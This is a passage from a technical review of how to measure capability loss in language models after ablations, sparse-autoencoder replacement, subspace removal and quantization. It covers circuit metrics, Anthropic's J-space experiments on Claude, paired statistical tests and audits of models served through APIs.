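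The choice of ablation affects scores even on a standard benchmark. Edge attribution patching on IOI in GPT-2 had a CMD of 0.03 (lower is better) when the search used activations from altered prompts, and 0.29 when it used average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark itself ablates with altered prompts. They also trained a model with a known circuit, which let them check the edges directly. On that model, average activations scored slightly better than altered prompts, at 0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect. This is only one model, but it suggests that some of the advantage of altered prompts on the benchmark came from using the same type of ablation in the search and the test.

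Later work has largely kept these measures. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on an open competition in locating circuits, uses both, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports both but objects that CMD penalizes methods for finding negative components. The objection has some force, because a search that adds the strongest components first may add a powerful negative head to a small circuit before it has added all the helpful heads that offset it. The circuit's logit difference is then too low, even though every component in it belongs there.

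*PatchBench* (2026) uses the term "activation patching" in a different sense, for methods that steer a model away from unwanted behaviour by changing its activations. It tests these methods on prompts where each model had failed and on nearby prompts, and checks general knowledge with MMLU. Because it evaluates useful behaviour and collateral damage, it scores the responses rather than relying on a logit difference between two chosen tokens.

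### When other components compensate

Self-repair can make a component look unimportant even if it contributes a lot to an answer. Suppose a name mover head normally adds 3 to the logit difference. With the 70% compensation that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, ablating it would reduce the difference by only 0.9. A researcher who had set the threshold at 1 would leave the head out of the circuit.

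KL, answer probability and accuracy all understate what the head itself contributes, because they measure the final output after later components have compensated for its removal. A researcher can isolate the head's contribution by removing it while holding later components at their original activations. The smaller effect is the right one for judging what the model can still do, however, because the compensation is part of how the altered model works.

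Redundancy can completely hide a component's contribution. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right name. Removing either head alone changes nothing, but the model fails when both are removed. A search that scores heads individually would discard both, and the researcher would discover the mistake only by testing the whole resulting circuit.

The MIB results show that individual effects can be a poor guide to a circuit. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, measuring each edge's effect exactly gave a worse CMD (0.49) than estimating it with integrated gradients (0.02). Mueller and colleagues point out that an edge's individual effect may not predict what happens when many edges change together. They also used fewer examples for the exact method because it was slow, so the gap does not measure the size of this problem. On GPT-2, the exact method had the best score.

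### Preserving the loss or the whole distribution

Researchers also disagree about what a correct explanation of a model has to preserve. The dispute arose over causal scrubbing, a method that tests a proposed mechanism by replacing activations wherever the proposal implies that this should make no difference. Some researchers accept an unchanged average loss as support for the proposal, while others require the output distribution to stay the same on every prompt.

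An explanation can pass when judged by average loss but fail when judged by KL divergence. This is because improvements on some prompts can cancel out declines on others in the average loss, as they do in perplexity, but not in KL.

Supporters of the loss standard want to explain why a model performs well on a set of data, perhaps to predict whether it will perform well elsewhere. They regard changes that cancel out as interference between unrelated parts of the network. A KL test would penalize an explanation for leaving out this noise, even if understanding the noise would not help predict anything.

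Opponents of the loss standard argue that an explanation should be tested against what it claims. If a researcher claims that the model uses only the sign of some internal value, doubling that value should not change the outputs. If the outputs do change, the claim is wrong, even if some predictions improve and others worsen so that the average loss stays the same. The loss standard would let researchers dismiss such errors as random fluctuations, and it could hide a rule that has no net effect on the test data but matters on new data.

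Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether changes that cancel on one dataset will also cancel on another. Researchers can test this by repeating the replacements on different kinds of prompts. If the loss stays the same on all of them, the remaining KL more plausibly reflects noise. If the loss rises on some, the explanation omits something the model uses. For an auditor, the distributional standard is the safer starting point, but it is too strict as a final test of capability loss.

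### Right answers through an abnormal route

An intervention can mislead even when it has exactly the expected effect, because patching an activation may produce the right answer by triggering computations that the model never uses on ordinary text. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) deliberately created this situation by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

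The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so they did not affect the models' normal answers. They became active only when an intervention produced unusual internal activity. Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and making a verb agree with its subject. They then switched the pathways off, and if a successful intervention stopped working, they knew it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

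They first tested whether the altered activation's distance from normal activations, which compares internal states rather than output distributions, could identify false successes. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance for every model, so the false successes tended to be closer to normal activations than the genuine ones. This is probably because a hidden pathway can turn a small, ordinary-looking change into a new answer, while the model's own mechanism may need a larger change.

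Liu and Chen's alternative restricts each neuron later in the network to the range it covers in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the logit difference disappears. A large loss means that the answer depended on abnormal activity. When the hidden pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, this test separated false successes from genuine ones with scores between 0.82 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

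Methods that search for an effective intervention were especially likely to use the hidden pathways. Distributed alignment search trains a direction in the activations so that swapping the values along it between two prompts also swaps the answers. On the pronoun task, when the pathways used abnormal activity in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of the successes came through them. In those cases, a high success rate was almost no evidence about the model's own mechanism. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty for abnormal activity later in the network. This reduced the share of successes that came through the hidden pathways from nearly all to under 5%, and lowered the success rate only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

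The planted pathways show that the problem can occur, but not how often it occurs naturally. In unmodified models, ordinary patching showed no sign of it, and at most 0.8% of the successes of any standard intervention depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. The exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the successes on verb agreement relied on abnormal activity when Liu and Chen barred the search from the most obvious directions. They call these cases candidates because later components may compensate when the test restricts earlier ones, which would distort the result.

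The low figures for ordinary interventions are only partly reassuring. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80% to 94% of false successes that involved abnormal activity in individual neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that involved only abnormal combinations of activity. A positive result is a good reason to distrust an intervention, but an intervention that passes the check may still not have worked through the model's normal mechanism.

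## Replacing activations and removing subspaces

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to approximate a model's activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Interpretability researchers study these features because they are often easier to understand than raw activations, so they need to know how much the approximation leaves out. They usually audit this by running the model on ordinary text with one layer's activations replaced by the autoencoder's reconstructions, then measuring the rise in loss or the KL divergence from the original outputs.

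### Loss recovered and its baseline

A rise in loss is hard to judge on its own, so researchers often compare it with the damage from ablating the same activations:

loss recovered = (loss with ablation − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with ablation − original loss)

A value of 100% means the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and 0% means it is no better than the ablation. The percentage depends heavily on how much the ablation raises the loss. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 nats per token normally and 2.2 nats with the reconstruction.

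| Ablation used as the baseline | Loss with ablation (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros, where they wreck the model | 12.0 | 98% |
| Average activations, which do less harm | 6.0 | 95% |
| Zeros, at a component that matters little | 2.5 | 60% |

Loss rises by 0.2 nats in every row, which increases perplexity by 22%. A baseline of 12 nats is worse than a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens, which has a loss of 10.8 nats, so almost any reconstruction looks good compared with that baseline.

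*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Leo Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more demanding measure, the training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the original model running on reconstructed activations. The largest autoencoder, with 16 million features trained on GPT-4's activations, recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but the resulting loss was that expected of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

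Both figures can be true because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss only 12% higher. In the example above, the rise from 2.0 to 2.2 nats would be equivalent to training with about 85% less compute.

The conversion removes the arbitrary baseline but still starts from an average loss, which can hide the disappearance of a rare ability. The altered model also doesn't necessarily behave like a smaller one. A model trained with less compute is usually somewhat worse at many things, whereas a reconstruction might preserve most abilities and remove one completely.

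### Reconstruction errors compared with random errors

Researchers also judge autoencoders by reconstruction error, the distance between the real activation and its replacement. Wes Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested whether this distance predicts the effect on the output. For each activation in GPT-2 small, he compared the autoencoder's reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction produced roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence, depending on the layer.

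Because KL grows with the square of a small disturbance, a random error would have to be about 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as an autoencoder's error to cause the same KL. The autoencoders' errors were apparently concentrated in directions that affect the later layers strongly. Gurnee also ruled out one simple explanation, the tendency of autoencoders to shrink activations.

The comparison depends on what counts as a random error. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so errors drawn uniformly from all directions fall mostly where activations hardly vary. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) used a more realistic random baseline, and the KL from reconstruction errors no longer looked abnormally high. Gurnee's measurements still show that two errors of equal size can have very different effects on the output, but the measurements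 are weaker evidence of a defect specific to autoencoders.

An autoencoder may not be useful even if it has little effect on the output. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested more than 200 autoencoders for *SAEBench*, a set of eight evaluations, some of which test practical uses such as separating related concepts and removing knowledge. Improvements on the usual measures of sparsity and fidelity did not reliably lead to better practical results. The Matryoshka autoencoder, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, did slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at separating concepts, and its advantage grew with dictionary size.

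### Finding the J-space

An autoencoder audit replaces the whole activation at a layer and measures how little changes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) removed a small part of the activations in Anthropic's Claude models to test which abilities depended on it. That part consists of representations that make the model more likely to produce particular words, immediately or later in the text.

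They found these representations with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures how a small change to an activation at one layer affects the model's final layer, at the same position and all later ones. Averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix for each layer. Combining this matrix with the model's output weights gives one direction in activation space for each token in the vocabulary.

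Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate a general readiness to mention "spider" from the effect of a spider-related activation in one sentence. In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The "spider" direction was strongly active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped it for the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

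The vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so the directions together may span the entire activation space, in which case removing them all would leave nothing. The J-space is therefore the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions, typically no more than 25, rather than a fixed subspace. At any one position, it accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

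Results for the J-lens show that matching a model's outputs is different from explaining them. An older method, the tuned lens, trains a map at each layer to predict the model's final output. It came closest to the true next-token distribution at every layer, as measured by KL divergence, while the J-lens was furthest away through most of the network. But on six sets of prompts with a known hidden step, the J-lens identified that step most often, and the tuned lens usually did worst because it tended to output the final answer instead.

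### The ablation and its effects

To ablate the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active J-lens directions at each token position and removed the activation's component along each one. They did this across a band of layers, and the width of the band determined whether the ablation was light, medium or heavy. They did not remove the directions for the unmodified model's ten most probable next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply prevent the model from outputting those tokens.

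They first checked the ablation on 50 questions that require a hidden step, like the one about the spider. The unmodified Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of them correctly, while the heavily ablated model got almost none right. They then ran a wider set of fourteen tasks, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 for comparison.

| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Score stayed at or near the original, even under heavy ablation | MMLU, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
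| Score fell well below that of the unmodified Haiku 4.5 | questions with a hidden step, TriviaQA, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, summarizing, translating, writing sonnets |
| Much more robust with written steps than without | GSM8K |

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, says that the ablated model still interacted normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. The model could still pick the right answer from the options on MMLU, but it was much worse at producing answers unaided on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The summary's claim that recalling simple facts does not involve the J-space is therefore too broad.

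The same distinction fits most of the other results. In every task where performance held up, the model chose among a few answers or copied words from a passage, while most tasks where performance dropped required it to produce something that wasn't in the prompt. Translation and summarizing are not obviously higher-order reasoning, but they require the model to generate text that depends on understanding the whole input.

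The ablation might have removed some answers directly. It spared only words that the model was likely to produce next, so it did not protect words that belonged several tokens later. The J-lens is designed to find words that the model may produce later, so open-ended answers could fail even if the model's reasoning were intact.

The GSM8K results are harder to explain this way, because the problems require an open-ended answer whether or not the model writes out its steps. The ablated model was substantially more robust on the same problems when it wrote the steps down. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replaced intermediate results the model would otherwise have had to hold in the J-space.

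The J-space may still play a part in the tasks that survived the ablation, because the J-lens can only name concepts that fit in a single token and the ablation may have left longer ones in place. In a separate test, the researchers swapped the direction for one concept with the direction for another and checked whether facts about it changed accordingly. This worked for 42 of 48 facts about countries but for none of 48 about number words unless they doubled the strength of the swap. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens may have found the wrong directions for them.

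### Distances and controls

Gurnee and colleagues measure distance by how often the ablated model's top-1 prediction matches the original model's on ordinary text. At most positions, the ablation changed predictions much less than it changed answers to the questions with a hidden step. Where it did change predictions, the model usually produced a fluent but generic continuation. For example, it no longer used a botanist's nationality to predict the rest of a passage about a plant species.

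They used KL divergence in a smaller experiment, which removed only the direction for the hidden step, but not to measure this ablation. On questions with a hidden step, removing the J-lens direction caused about twice as much KL divergence as removing the corresponding direction from either of two older lenses. This suggests that the J-lens direction has a larger effect on the output, whether that effect is good or bad.

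The main ablation was compared with removing random directions over the medium range of layers. This comparison can be very weak, because ten random directions in a 5,000-dimensional space contain on average only 0.2% of an activation's squared length, while the ablation removes the most active J-lens directions.

In a separate experiment with a stronger control, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the J-space of several Claude models in a narrower band of layers and asked the models to describe their experiences. The descriptions remained fluent but became more detached and mechanical. Other disturbances of the same size at every position and layer left the style nearly unchanged. But disturbances of the same size can affect the outputs differently, as the comparison between autoencoder errors and random errors shows.

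None of the controls they describe matched the J-space ablation on KL. Removing the J-space may therefore have disturbed the outputs more than the controls did, and any intervention with an equally large effect might have damaged the same tasks. The scores are some evidence against this, because general damage severe enough to push TriviaQA well below the smaller model's score would probably have lowered MMLU too. However, the ability to choose an answer may be easier to preserve than the ability to produce one.

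The models also stayed fluent only within limits. In the experiment on descriptions of experience, removing more directions, or removing them in later layers, tended to make the responses incoherent. Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its style changed. *J-Space* (2026), an independent article about the research, reasonably calls the selectivity substantial but not absolute.

### Changing one concept

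The best evidence that the J-space has a specific role comes from experiments that changed one concept and left the rest of the activation alone. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, each in a language that the text never named, and swapped the direction for that language with another language's, in one case replacing "Spanish" with "French".

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
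|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | yes | yes |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |

The answers to the questions about the language changed on essentially every trial, while the continuations and the detection of a change in language hardly changed. General damage cannot easily explain this pattern, because the altered model gave specific answers that would have been correct for a French passage. The distributional distance would have been small if measured on the continuation but very large if measured on the answer to the first question.

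In another experiment, the researchers divided their representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part held only about 6% to 7% of the variation. They asked the model to think of an item in some category and name it, and tried to substitute a different item using each part. Even after they scaled both parts to the same size, the J-space part brought the new item into the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest.

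They also studied the attention heads that carry J-space content between tokens. They switched off the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that did this most strongly, and compared the result with switching off the same number of random heads in those layers. In one test, the model had to report a concept that the researchers had added to its activations. It normally succeeded up to 54% of the time.

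| Heads switched off | Most probable token changed, ordinary text | Reported the added concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54% |
| Random heads | 2% | no decline |
| Heads that carry J-space content | 5% | 9% |

A token flip rate of 5% is common among the compressed models that Felicio studied, and would not normally suggest that a model had lost most of a capability. Switching off random heads caused fewer flips, so this control did not match the distance either. Switching off more of them until they also changed 5% of the predictions would have made a fairer comparison.

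### The neuroscientists' commentary

Global workspace theory inspired the experiments. It holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized processes at once. Anthropic invited comments from two of the theory's developers, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. In the resulting collection, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they interpret the ablation as leaving most basic capacities intact while selectively impairing flexible reasoning. Their analogy does not depend on whether Claude has subjective experiences.

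They suggested further tests from research on human consciousness. In one, a person has to avoid an obvious response. Gurnee and colleagues adapted this by showing the model descriptions, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asking it to name either the country or a different one. With the "France" direction removed from the earlier layers of the J-space, the model could still name France, but it failed about five times as often when told to name a different country. An auditor who only asked the model to identify the country would have concluded that the intervention did no harm.

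Another proposed test measures whether the model can connect two events across a gap. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. Dehaene and colleagues report preliminary evidence that ablating the J-space impairs the prediction when the gap is long but not when the two words are adjacent. They call this a promising direction for future work. A longer gap may also make the prediction harder in general, so a convincing version would need to show that other interventions with similar effects on the output do not cause the same pattern.

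A larger uncertainty is how to decide in advance which tasks need the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks a model can still do after the ablation "automatic", but acknowledge that the distinction between automatic and flexible tasks is not always intuitive and that they cannot predict it for an arbitrary task. They suggest that automatic processing could be defined as processing that does not depend on the J-space. If so, the claim that automatic processing survives the ablation would be true by definition. The individual results would still be informative, but they would not test a prediction about automatic and flexible processing.

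### Whether similar outputs imply similar representations

Researchers who see a small KL after replacing an activation may be tempted to conclude that the model still represents its input in much the same way. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that this does not follow. Their result applies to models that compute probabilities as

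p(y | x) ∝ exp( f(x) · g(y) )

where f(x) is the model's final representation of the input and g(y) is a vector for each possible output. Most language models have this form, with the preceding text as x and the next token as y.

If two such models have the same output distribution for every input, and their vectors are varied enough to use every dimension, their representations must be the same up to a linear transformation. A linear transformation can rotate or stretch the whole space, but it cannot rearrange the representations of individual inputs arbitrarily. Nielsen and colleagues showed that when the distributions are merely close, the representations can be far from any linear transformation of each other, however small the KL divergence.

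A classifier with three labels illustrates how this can happen. For every photograph of a cat, model A gives "cat" a logit 15 higher than "dog" and 25 higher than "truck". Model B does the same for half of the photographs, but swaps the logits for "dog" and "truck" on the others. Both models are almost certain that every photograph shows a cat. On the photographs where their logits differ, the KL divergence is only about 0.000003 nats.

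Model B's representation nevertheless divides the photographs into two groups that model A does not distinguish, so no transformation of model A's representation could recover the division. This difference adds little to the KL divergence because the models disagree about labels with almost no probability.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Models that fitted the data almost equally well could still have dissimilar representations. They then defined a stricter distance between distributions. Models that are close by this measure must have similar representations. On artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations.

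The theorem concerns the final representation, from which the model computes its output directly. Activations in earlier layers can differ even more, because later layers can discard or undo a change. In the experiment with the Spanish passages, the altered model kept writing fluent Spanish even though its J-space now contained "French". The change showed only when the researchers asked a question whose answer depended on it.

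## Designing task tests and combining them with a distance

Task tests can detect a loss that a distance misses, but they also miss real losses and produce false positives, so an auditor learns more by using both. The distance measures how much an intervention changed the model overall, and the task tests show whether one ability declined more than a change of that size would explain.

### How task tests fail

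Many tests have too few questions. A model that gets 70% of 500 questions right has a standard error of about 2 points, so its score could easily be 68% or 72% on another 500 questions of the same kind.

Scores also vary when the model is unchanged. Helcig and colleagues attribute variation of about 1% to random sampling, and rounding errors can also change answers. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice with the same command, and 1.3% of its answers flipped between right and wrong. Changing the processors or the serving software flipped 2.4% to 2.8%, although neither would matter in exact arithmetic. On one reasoning test, changing only the processors raised accuracy by 0.53 points.

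A test can also be too easy or too hard to reveal a loss in capability. If an intervention lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.99 to 0.70, a model that always picks its most probable answer still gets full marks. Kübler and colleagues had to drop a mathematics test for Llama-3.3-70B because even the original model scored close to zero, leaving almost no room for a decline. The software apparently could not parse the model's answers.

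Prompts and scoring rules can matter as much as the intervention. Singh changed the evaluation settings for one unmodified model in five ways and counted how many answers flipped between right and wrong. Each change flipped 0.84 to 1.59 times as many answers as quantizing the model did on average. Software faults can have larger effects. In the Amazon tests, a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B scored 17.7%, while the original scored 57.2%. The drop was much smaller when the researchers spot-checked the same weights in different software, so they suspected a bug in the serving program.

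Finally, a test covers only what its designer thought to measure. One of Helcig and colleagues' quantized Qwen models matched the original's accuracy but wrote 2.2% more reasoning tokens on school mathematics problems, which makes it more expensive to run but would not show up in an accuracy score. A less compressed version, built to keep the output distribution almost unchanged, did not have this increase.

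### McNemar's paired test

The paired test makes the best use of a limited number of questions. Both models answer the same questions, and the auditor sorts the results into four groups by whether each model answered correctly. For example, an intervention might flip 60 of 500 answers.

| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Changed model right | 308 | 18 |
| Changed model wrong | 42 | 132 |

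The 440 questions on which the models agree contribute equally to both scores, so the test sets them aside. That leaves 42 losses and 18 gains. If the intervention were as likely to help as to harm, each flip would be like a coin toss, and the difference between losses and gains would have a standard deviation of √60, or about 7.7. The test statistic is

z = (losses − gains) / √(losses + gains)

which here is 24/7.7, or about 3.1. A second intervention might also flip 60 answers but with 33 losses and 27 gains.

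| Losses | Gains | Change in score | z | Chance of a result this bad without a real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 18 | −4.8 points | 3.1 | 0.13% |
| 33 | 27 | −1.2 points | 0.8 | 26% |

The volume is 60 in both cases, but only the first intervention gives good evidence of harm. This verdict depends heavily on pairing the models' answers by question. If an auditor compared 70.0% with 65.2% as if the models had answered separate sets of questions, z would be only 1.6, just short of the usual one-sided threshold of 1.645.

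Kübler and colleagues use an exact version, which calculates the coin-toss probability directly and counts only evidence that the model got worse. They apply it to six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Version | Answers flipped | Change in accuracy | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | 1.3% | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
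| 8-bit floating-point version (FP8) | 8.7% | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and stored intermediate results | 9.0% | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 points | below 0.00000000000001 |

The middle two rows show the same pattern as the invented example, in real data. The two versions flipped almost the same number of answers, yet one showed no loss and the other showed a clear loss.

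The paper also reports a statistically significant loss of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model, with a p-value of 0.025. This evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests because the researchers tested 17 altered models or setups, and at a 5% threshold they should expect about one false alarm in every 20 harmless changes. A statistically significant loss can also be too small to matter, and few users would notice a loss of 0.3 points.

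### How many questions a one-point loss requires

The uncertainty in a paired comparison comes from the flips. With N questions, the standard error of the change in score is about √(flip rate / N). For an 80% chance of detecting a true loss with a 5% false-alarm rate, the loss has to be about 2.49 standard errors. Rearranging gives

N ≈ 6.18 × flip rate / loss²

with the flip rate and the loss written as fractions.

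| Answers flipped | Questions to detect a 1-point loss | Questions to detect a 2-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,850 | 460 |
| 5% | 3,090 | 770 |
| 12% | 7,420 | 1,850 |
| 20% | 12,370 | 3,090 |

At the 12% flip rate of the earlier example, a 500-question test has a 16% chance of detecting a one-point loss. It would reliably detect only losses of about 4 points or more.

To show that a model is unharmed, the auditor must state the largest tolerable difference in advance and then rule out anything larger. Singh recommends two one-sided tests, one against an excessive loss and one against an excessive gain. The model passes if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the tolerance. For the intervention with 33 losses and 27 gains, the interval runs from about −3.7 to +1.3 points. With a tolerance of 2 points, the auditor can show neither harm nor equivalence.

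Most published comparisons are also inconclusive. At a tolerance of 2 points, 1,207 of the 1,707 in Singh's collection showed neither a detectable difference nor equivalence. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None came with a numerical tolerance stated in advance or with question-by-question results for the tasks in the claim.

Singh calculates that, at a flip rate of 12%, an equivalence test needs 1,855 questions for a tolerance of 2 points and 7,420 for a tolerance of 1 point. These sample sizes are meant to give equally accurate models an 80% chance of passing. However, an equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, and the formula gives each of them an 80% chance. Equally accurate models pass both only about 60% of the time, so an 80% chance of passing both would require about 2,570 and 10,280 questions. Singh's figures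 are correct for an auditor who only needs to rule out a loss, because that requires only one of the two tests.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving effort by removing questions that rarely flip. They ran the original model ten times on a large knowledge and reasoning test, with a little randomness in its answers, and found that 5,604 of 12,032 questions always gave the same result. Removing them nearly halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the flips caused by two kinds of quantization. This works well for finding small, diffuse damage, but an auditor looking for a lost ability should keep the questions that the original model always gets right, because they are the most likely to reveal the loss.

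Adding questions to a test does not show whether its result holds for other versions of the intervention. Many quantization methods use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Singh compared two 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, using five samples for each of eight combinations of model and task. In five of the eight, the choice of sample changed which method scored higher. Ablations can involve similar choices, such as which prompts to use when calculating an average activation, so an auditor should repeat the ablation with different prompts.

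### A battery of separate abilities

Averaging over many tasks can hide a loss, just as averaging a distance can. Suppose an auditor tests ten abilities. One has 30 losses and 10 gains, and each of the other nine has 50 of each. The combined total is 480 losses and 460 gains, which gives a z of 0.65, although the affected ability has a z of 3.2 on its own.

Testing each ability separately creates the opposite problem of too many false alarms. Ten tests at a 5% threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine the results.

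| Method | How it works | Best for |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled test | adds up losses and gains from every task | damage spread over many tasks |
| Maximum drop | compares the largest z with the largest that chance would produce over the same number of tasks | damage to a single task |
| Fisher's method | combines the separate p-values | cases in between |

In the example, the maximum-drop test gives a p-value of about 0.01 and would detect the loss. The paper reports a similar pattern in an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, which lost only 0.11 points overall and passed the pooled test with a p-value of 0.21, but had a maximum-drop p-value of 0.014.

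The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of formula. A battery should test the ability that the intervention targets, closely related abilities, and some unrelated ones. It should test whether the model can produce an answer as well as choose one from a list, since the J-space ablation affected these differently. It also needs a few questions so easy that only a broken prompt or scoring rule would explain a failure.

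Distances can help auditors find abilities that nobody thought to test. If many of the passages where the two models differ most involve, say, units of measurement, the auditor can write a test of unit conversion. The test must use new questions, because reusing passages chosen for their large differences would exaggerate the problem.

### Controls with the same distance

Damaging any part of a network badly enough will lower its scores, and fragile abilities will decline first, so even a well-measured capability loss does not show that an intervention removed a specific ability. To separate specific from general damage, the auditor needs to compare the intervention with random ones that disturb the model as much.

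The auditor first measures the KL that the intervention causes on a fixed set of general text. The auditor then makes random interventions of the same type, such as ablating randomly chosen heads in the same layers, and adjusts their strength until each causes the same KL on that text. Finally, the auditor runs the same task tests on all the altered models.

If the target ability falls much further under the real intervention than under the random ones, general damage is a poor explanation of the loss. Twenty random interventions are a reasonable minimum, because if the real one were no different from them, it would have only a 1 in 21 chance of causing the largest loss.

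The autoencoder errors showed that matching the size of the change inside the network is not enough, and the experiments on Claude's attention heads showed the same for matching the number of components.

Felicio's comparison of compression methods with random noise in the weights comes closest to this design. The results suggest that disturbances matched on KL on one text will also cause roughly the same number of token flips, at least if they resemble compression. Felicio did not use matched noise to isolate an ability, so the design is a reasonable extension of the evidence but not an established procedure.

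The text used for matching affects what the control can show. Matching on general text shows whether the target ability suffered more than expected from a model that is this different overall. But an intervention designed to spare general text will pass easily, as Wang and colleagues' removal of programming neurons would have. Matching on the target text is stricter because it shows whether the intervention did more harm than other disturbances that changed the same kind of output just as much. Reaching that KL with random ablations may require damaging the whole model, in which case the auditor should expect every score to fall and look at the pattern across tasks.

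### Varying the dose

Ablating a component completely shows the effect at only one strength. The auditor can also remove a quarter, half and three quarters of the component's activation, measuring KL and every task score at each step. An ability that depends on the component should decline steadily while unrelated abilities stay level. If nothing changes until the last step, when every score collapses, the ablation has probably pushed the network into a state that later layers cannot handle.

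Some tasks are more sensitive to damage than others, which can look like a selective loss. Mathematics often declines before simple factual recall, so at a moderate dose almost any damage might appear specific to mathematics. The random interventions therefore need a dose curve too, so that each task's curve under the tested intervention can be compared with its curve under random ones.

A second ablation with the opposite effect strengthens the evidence that the damage is specific to a task. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, removing MLP neurons selected on code harmed programming far more than mathematics, and removing those selected on mathematics did the reverse. A difference in fragility between the two tasks cannot explain both results.

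If the claim is that an ability is gone, the final step is brief retraining, with the original model and a model that never had the ability as comparisons. The ablation has to stay in place during retraining, because otherwise the model could start using the removed component again.

### Audits through an interface

Customers who use a model over the internet usually see only its text, so they cannot compute KL directly. Gao and colleagues' test of such services counts the positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same token or character. It then calculates

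distance = average match within the reference + average match within the service − 2 × average match between them

Suppose two reference completions match at 12 positions on average, two completions from the service match at 14, and a reference completion and a service completion match at 10. Before any rescaling, the distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10, or 6. To find out whether chance could explain this distance, the auditor shuffles the completions between the two groups many times and recalculates it after each shuffle.

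With ten completions for each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as quantization and watermarking. But a detected change does not imply lost ability. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B failed the test, and its outputs were about as far from those of Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Its samples suggested less varied text, which a different sampling setting could produce without removing anything the model knew.

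Later papers differ on how well such tests detect quantization. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the detection rate of Gao and colleagues' test for quantized versions of smaller models was usually about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. It also warns that differences in serving software can cause false results. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) suggests that the prompts may explain part of the disagreement. A 4-bit version of a small Qwen model was detected in 42% of responses to a prompt with many plausible answers, but in only 6% when the answer was more predictable, close to the false-alarm rate of about 5%.

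The tests that detect change most efficiently are also the least informative about ability. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which the top two tokens are almost exactly tied. They send each candidate prompt three times at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so monitoring these prompts costs about a thirtieth as much as using earlier methods that see only the output text. But almost any change would flip these answers, including a harmless one, so a flip is weak evidence that the model has lost ability.

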